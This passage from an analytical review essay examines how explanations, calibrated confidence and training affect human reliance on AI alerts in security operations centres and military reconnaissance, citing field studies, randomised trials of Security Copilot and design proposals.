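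One interviewee called an alert "kind of worthless" without context, such as what the affected machine does. Eriksson gives the example of a large outgoing transfer that looks like data theft until the analyst learns that the recipient is a backup service. SHAP cannot supply this fact if the detector never received it. A justification useful for triage therefore has to combine the reasons for the alert with information from outside the detector.

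The interviewees rated the two alerts about equally for clarity and for how much time they would save, but thought the network's alert required more knowledge. Eriksson did not measure accuracy. Both alerts were correct, so the interviews could not show whether the text would help anyone reject a false alarm.

### Language-model assistants at work

Some analysts now ask language models questions during their work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. That is about seven queries per analyst per month, so they almost certainly did not consult it about every alert. They most often asked what a command does (31 per cent of queries), and next most often asked for help with writing and editing (22 per cent).

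According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), these analysts used GPT-4 to interpret technical data and made the decisions themselves. This offers limited protection if the interpretation is wrong. If GPT-4 described a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst might close the alert without having asked the model for a verdict. Counts of queries and subjects cannot show how often this happened.

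*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the model, they saved effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a project in which researchers built an assistant, introduced it in a working SOC and observed its use while working there as analysts. Observation can reveal habits that logs do not record, such as copying an answer without reading it, but measuring appropriate reliance also requires knowing which answers were wrong. Over-reliance was a central concern for the 25 SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, but this does not show how common it is.

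Randomised trials can measure an assistant's effect more directly. Microsoft ran three trials of its own product, Security Copilot. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* summarises the trial by Edelman and colleagues (2023). Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, report the next, and Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, the most recent:

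| Participants | Results with the assistant |
|---|---|
| 149 novice security analysts (2023) | 26% faster; 7% more accurate |
| IT administrators (2024) | 30% less time; 35% more accurate; high satisfaction |
| Analysts judging emails reported as phishing (2025) | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails correctly identified per minute; 77% more accurate |

The administrators dealt with sign-in and device problems, not threats. The phishing trial is the most relevant because the agent gave a verdict on each email and explained it. Bono reports that the explanations and the agent's ordering of the emails both made analysts more efficient.

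Putting malicious emails first can help an analyst find them much faster, even if the analyst's judgment is no better. Suppose that 10 of 100 emails are malicious and each takes a minute to check (invented figures). In random order, the analyst finds one malicious email every ten minutes on average. If the agent puts all ten at the top, the analyst finds one per minute for the first ten minutes, which is ten times as fast.

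The gain in accuracy is also less informative than it looks. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a 77 per cent improvement means the control group was right at most 56 per cent of the time. Analysts who start so low can improve greatly just by agreeing with an accurate agent.

On over-reliance, Bono reports that analysts were not prone to accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. This is the most encouraging of the field results, but it covers only emails the agent labelled malicious. To catch a phishing email wrongly labelled harmless, an analyst has to reject a reassuring verdict. Analysts with the agent spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails. If they took that time from emails the agent had labelled harmless, they may have become less likely to catch phishing that it missed.

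### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

One of Eriksson's interviewees imagined that on some days analysts would have time only for alerts scoring above 60 per cent. Such a cut-off reflects the workload but not the harm done by a missed attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose calculating the threshold from the harm done by both missed attacks and false alarms.

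Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing a real attack costs M, and investigating a harmless event costs F. Closing the alert therefore has an expected cost of p × M, and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The analyst should investigate if:

p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives:

p ≥ F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an attack is ten times as harmful as investigating a false alarm, an analyst should investigate any alert whose probability of being a real attack is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. For an alert with a probability of 12 per cent, the expected loss is 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 from closing it and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 from investigating it. The analyst should therefore investigate, although the alert is probably false. An analyst using a cut-off of 60 per cent would close it.

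The calculation works only if the probabilities are realistic, so Chowdhury and Tanvir first calibrate the detector's scores. Their proposed display shows the calibrated confidence, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation to investigate or close. A written justification could give the probability and the costs separately: "This alert is 12 per cent likely to be an attack. Investigate, because a missed attack would cost ten times as much as a false alarm." A display that showed only "attack" would be wrong for about seven out of eight such alerts.

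Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the proposal on simulated analysts, not people. The simulated analysts triaged alerts from two detectors by fixed rules. With only a label, they investigated if the detector's score was at least 50 per cent. With uncalibrated confidence on display, they waited for 70 per cent. With the proposed display, they used the 9 per cent threshold:

| Detector | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
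|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Uncalibrated confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Uncalibrated confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The proposed rule greatly reduces missed attacks but causes more false alarms. However, the simulated analysts always followed it, so the results provide no evidence about the display's effect. A security team could achieve the same by programming the threshold into the detector. Chowdhury and Tanvir also conclude that uncalibrated confidence makes triage worse, but this follows from their assumption that analysts wait for 70 per cent confidence. With the random forest, uncalibrated confidence even lowered the total cost slightly.

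The proposal includes a safety rule that sends very uncertain alerts for investigation even if they fall below the threshold. The rule has no effect at these costs because it applies to probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent, which are already far above the 9 per cent threshold.

A more serious omission is the limit on analysts' time. If an investigation takes 20 minutes, one analyst can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift, wherever the alert threshold is set. Once there are more alerts than analysts can investigate, each false alarm takes time away from another alert that may be real, so the harm it does is no longer fixed. A justification that helps analysts dismiss false alarms quickly and correctly would then also help them find more attacks.

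Chowdhury and Tanvir plan an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners in which they will count missed attacks and false alarms separately. The plan does not include a step where participants judge an alert before they see the detector's output, so the experiment could not measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

Designers also have to decide how to express the probability. US Navy officers preferred words to numbers for threat ratings because numbers seemed too exact. Research reviewed in *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) supports using numbers. People interpret words such as "likely" differently even when the words are defined, and they estimated probabilities better from numbers, with or without words, than from words alone. In one study, less experienced analysts were overconfident with numbers, but numbers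 were generally associated with more accurate predictions and less risky decisions.

### Military designs

For a weapon, by contrast, a wrongful attack may be worse than a missed enemy. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that designers who act in good faith will accept more missed enemies to avoid attacking the wrong targets. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The law does not assign numerical weights to the two errors, but if a wrongful attack were ten times as bad as a missed enemy, the same formula would give a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. The words "probably hostile" could therefore justify investigating an alert but not firing.

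*Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool* (Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony, 2019) describes DAART, a system for guarding military bases. It learns what cameras and other sensors normally record at a site and alerts the operator to anything unusual. The operator then dismisses the alert or names the threat. The designers proposed marking the unusual part of the image, showing a normal image for comparison and listing possible labels, such as "smoke bomb", "fire" and "fog". The comparison suits the task because an unusual event is not necessarily hostile, and the operator can see what has changed.

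The designers' advice to display confidence only when it is high is less sound. They based it on earlier research that found low figures reduce trust, but low figures allowed the reconnaissance robot's teammates to catch its mistakes. Hiding low figures from DAART's operators could raise their trust but make it less well calibrated. DAART also learns from its operators' answers, so an operator who accepts a wrong label may teach the system to repeat the error. Smith-Renner and colleagues proposed a study of trust and team performance with online participants, but had not yet run it.

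In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB present three designs. In the first, a submarine's camera detects a boat. The classifier assigns 28 per cent to "training ship", which the designers treat as more or less civilian, and 20 per cent to the military class "patrol boat". The screen warns the officer that the system cannot decide and describes the consequences of either mistake. The officer opens a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced each label, and sees that the bow contributed to the military label. The officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon, and the submarine dives to avoid a collision.

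The second design is for protecting a military camp. Bars show how much features such as speed and direction contributed to each threat assessment. Close-up cameras show that one group of approaching people is children at play, while a truck heading for the camp carries armed men. The system recommends a response to each, and the officer has to click to confirm that they have seen every update.

The third design is a chat assistant for a reconnaissance crew. It reports an enemy armoured vehicle, which then stops near a school. When the operator asks whether the vehicle is a valid target, the assistant says no and gives the school as the reason. A second assistant predicts where a hostile convoy could be attacked without endangering civilians. When the convoy reaches that area, the assistant reports that the convoy is now a valid target, and the operator verifies this and approves the attack.

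The school is a good reason to give because the operator can find it on the map. But a reason about the vehicle's surroundings doesn't show whether the vehicle is hostile. If the classifier had mistaken a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the assistant could give the same correct answer about the school and then approve the vehicle as a target once it drove away. The Canadian module that generated arguments for its engagement orders had the same gap.

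HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB illustrate the designs with schematic screens and do not report a test with operators. The submarine example favours the design because the classifier has low confidence about a type of boat that was apparently missing from its training data. If it had been wrong with high confidence, no warning would have appeared, and the officer might have had no reason to open the heat map.

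All three designs leave the final decision to a person and record what that person does. The record can help investigators establish who saw a warning, but a click does not prove the officer understood it. Van Gerwen and colleagues list a related bias, a false sense of validation, in which people act on less complete information because they believe a human is in the loop.

### Predictability and joint training

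Wood argues that operators need to predict a system's behaviour more than they need explanations of its decisions. Many automated weapons already in service use little or no AI. Close-in missile-defence systems, for example, identify threats mainly by speed and heading. An operator who knows when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without an explanation of each decision.

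Wood compares operating a more complex system to handling a military dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but has trained with it long enough to recognise when it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand dogs in general better but predict this one less well. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs. He could describe one as faster and more frantic, but a stranger would not know what to compare it with. He therefore wants armies to train people together with the particular system they will use.

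Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. A short one may omit the factor that caused the error, and a long one takes too much time in combat. Commanders might assume that anybody can operate a system that explains itself, and so cut training. They might also treat the existence of explanations as proof that the system is fit for use. He cites an image classifier whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same for one picture of a dog. The same problem could affect the submarine design, in which the officer depends on heat maps to resolve the doubt.

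HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, by contrast, hold that users must understand how a system reached its result before they can take responsibility for acting on it. Their argument does not rebut Wood's, because Wood also wants users to understand their systems but expects training to provide that understanding.

The robot experiments provide a better reply to Wood. The military students got feedback after every building, but none completed a mission without a mistake unless the robot displayed its confidence. Experience helped them only when the display gave them a sign they could use to recognise a wrong label. Wood's handler also relies on a visible sign, the dog's frantic sniffing. The comparison is not entirely fair to Wood, because the students had only eight short missions and believed they had a new robot each time, whereas a handler spends far longer with one dog.

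The USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner is hard to fit into a strict division between explanation and training. Wood blames overconfidence, a poor interface and failures of cooperation rather than an opaque system. However, a display that listed the airliner's climb as evidence against an attack would have been both a better interface and a kind of explanation.

Wood accepts that explanations may help a well-trained team, and considers them clearly valuable for the engineers who design and repair the systems. A SOC or a ship's crew could combine explanations with training by practising on the display they will actually use. Instructors would mix in false alarms and confident errors, ask trainees for a judgment before showing the label, and tell them afterwards which labels were wrong. The results would also give each trainee's RAIR and RSR. These exercises could not fully prepare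 anyone for an attacker's new methods or equipment, so trainees would also need to practise checking justifications against the original logs or sensor data.
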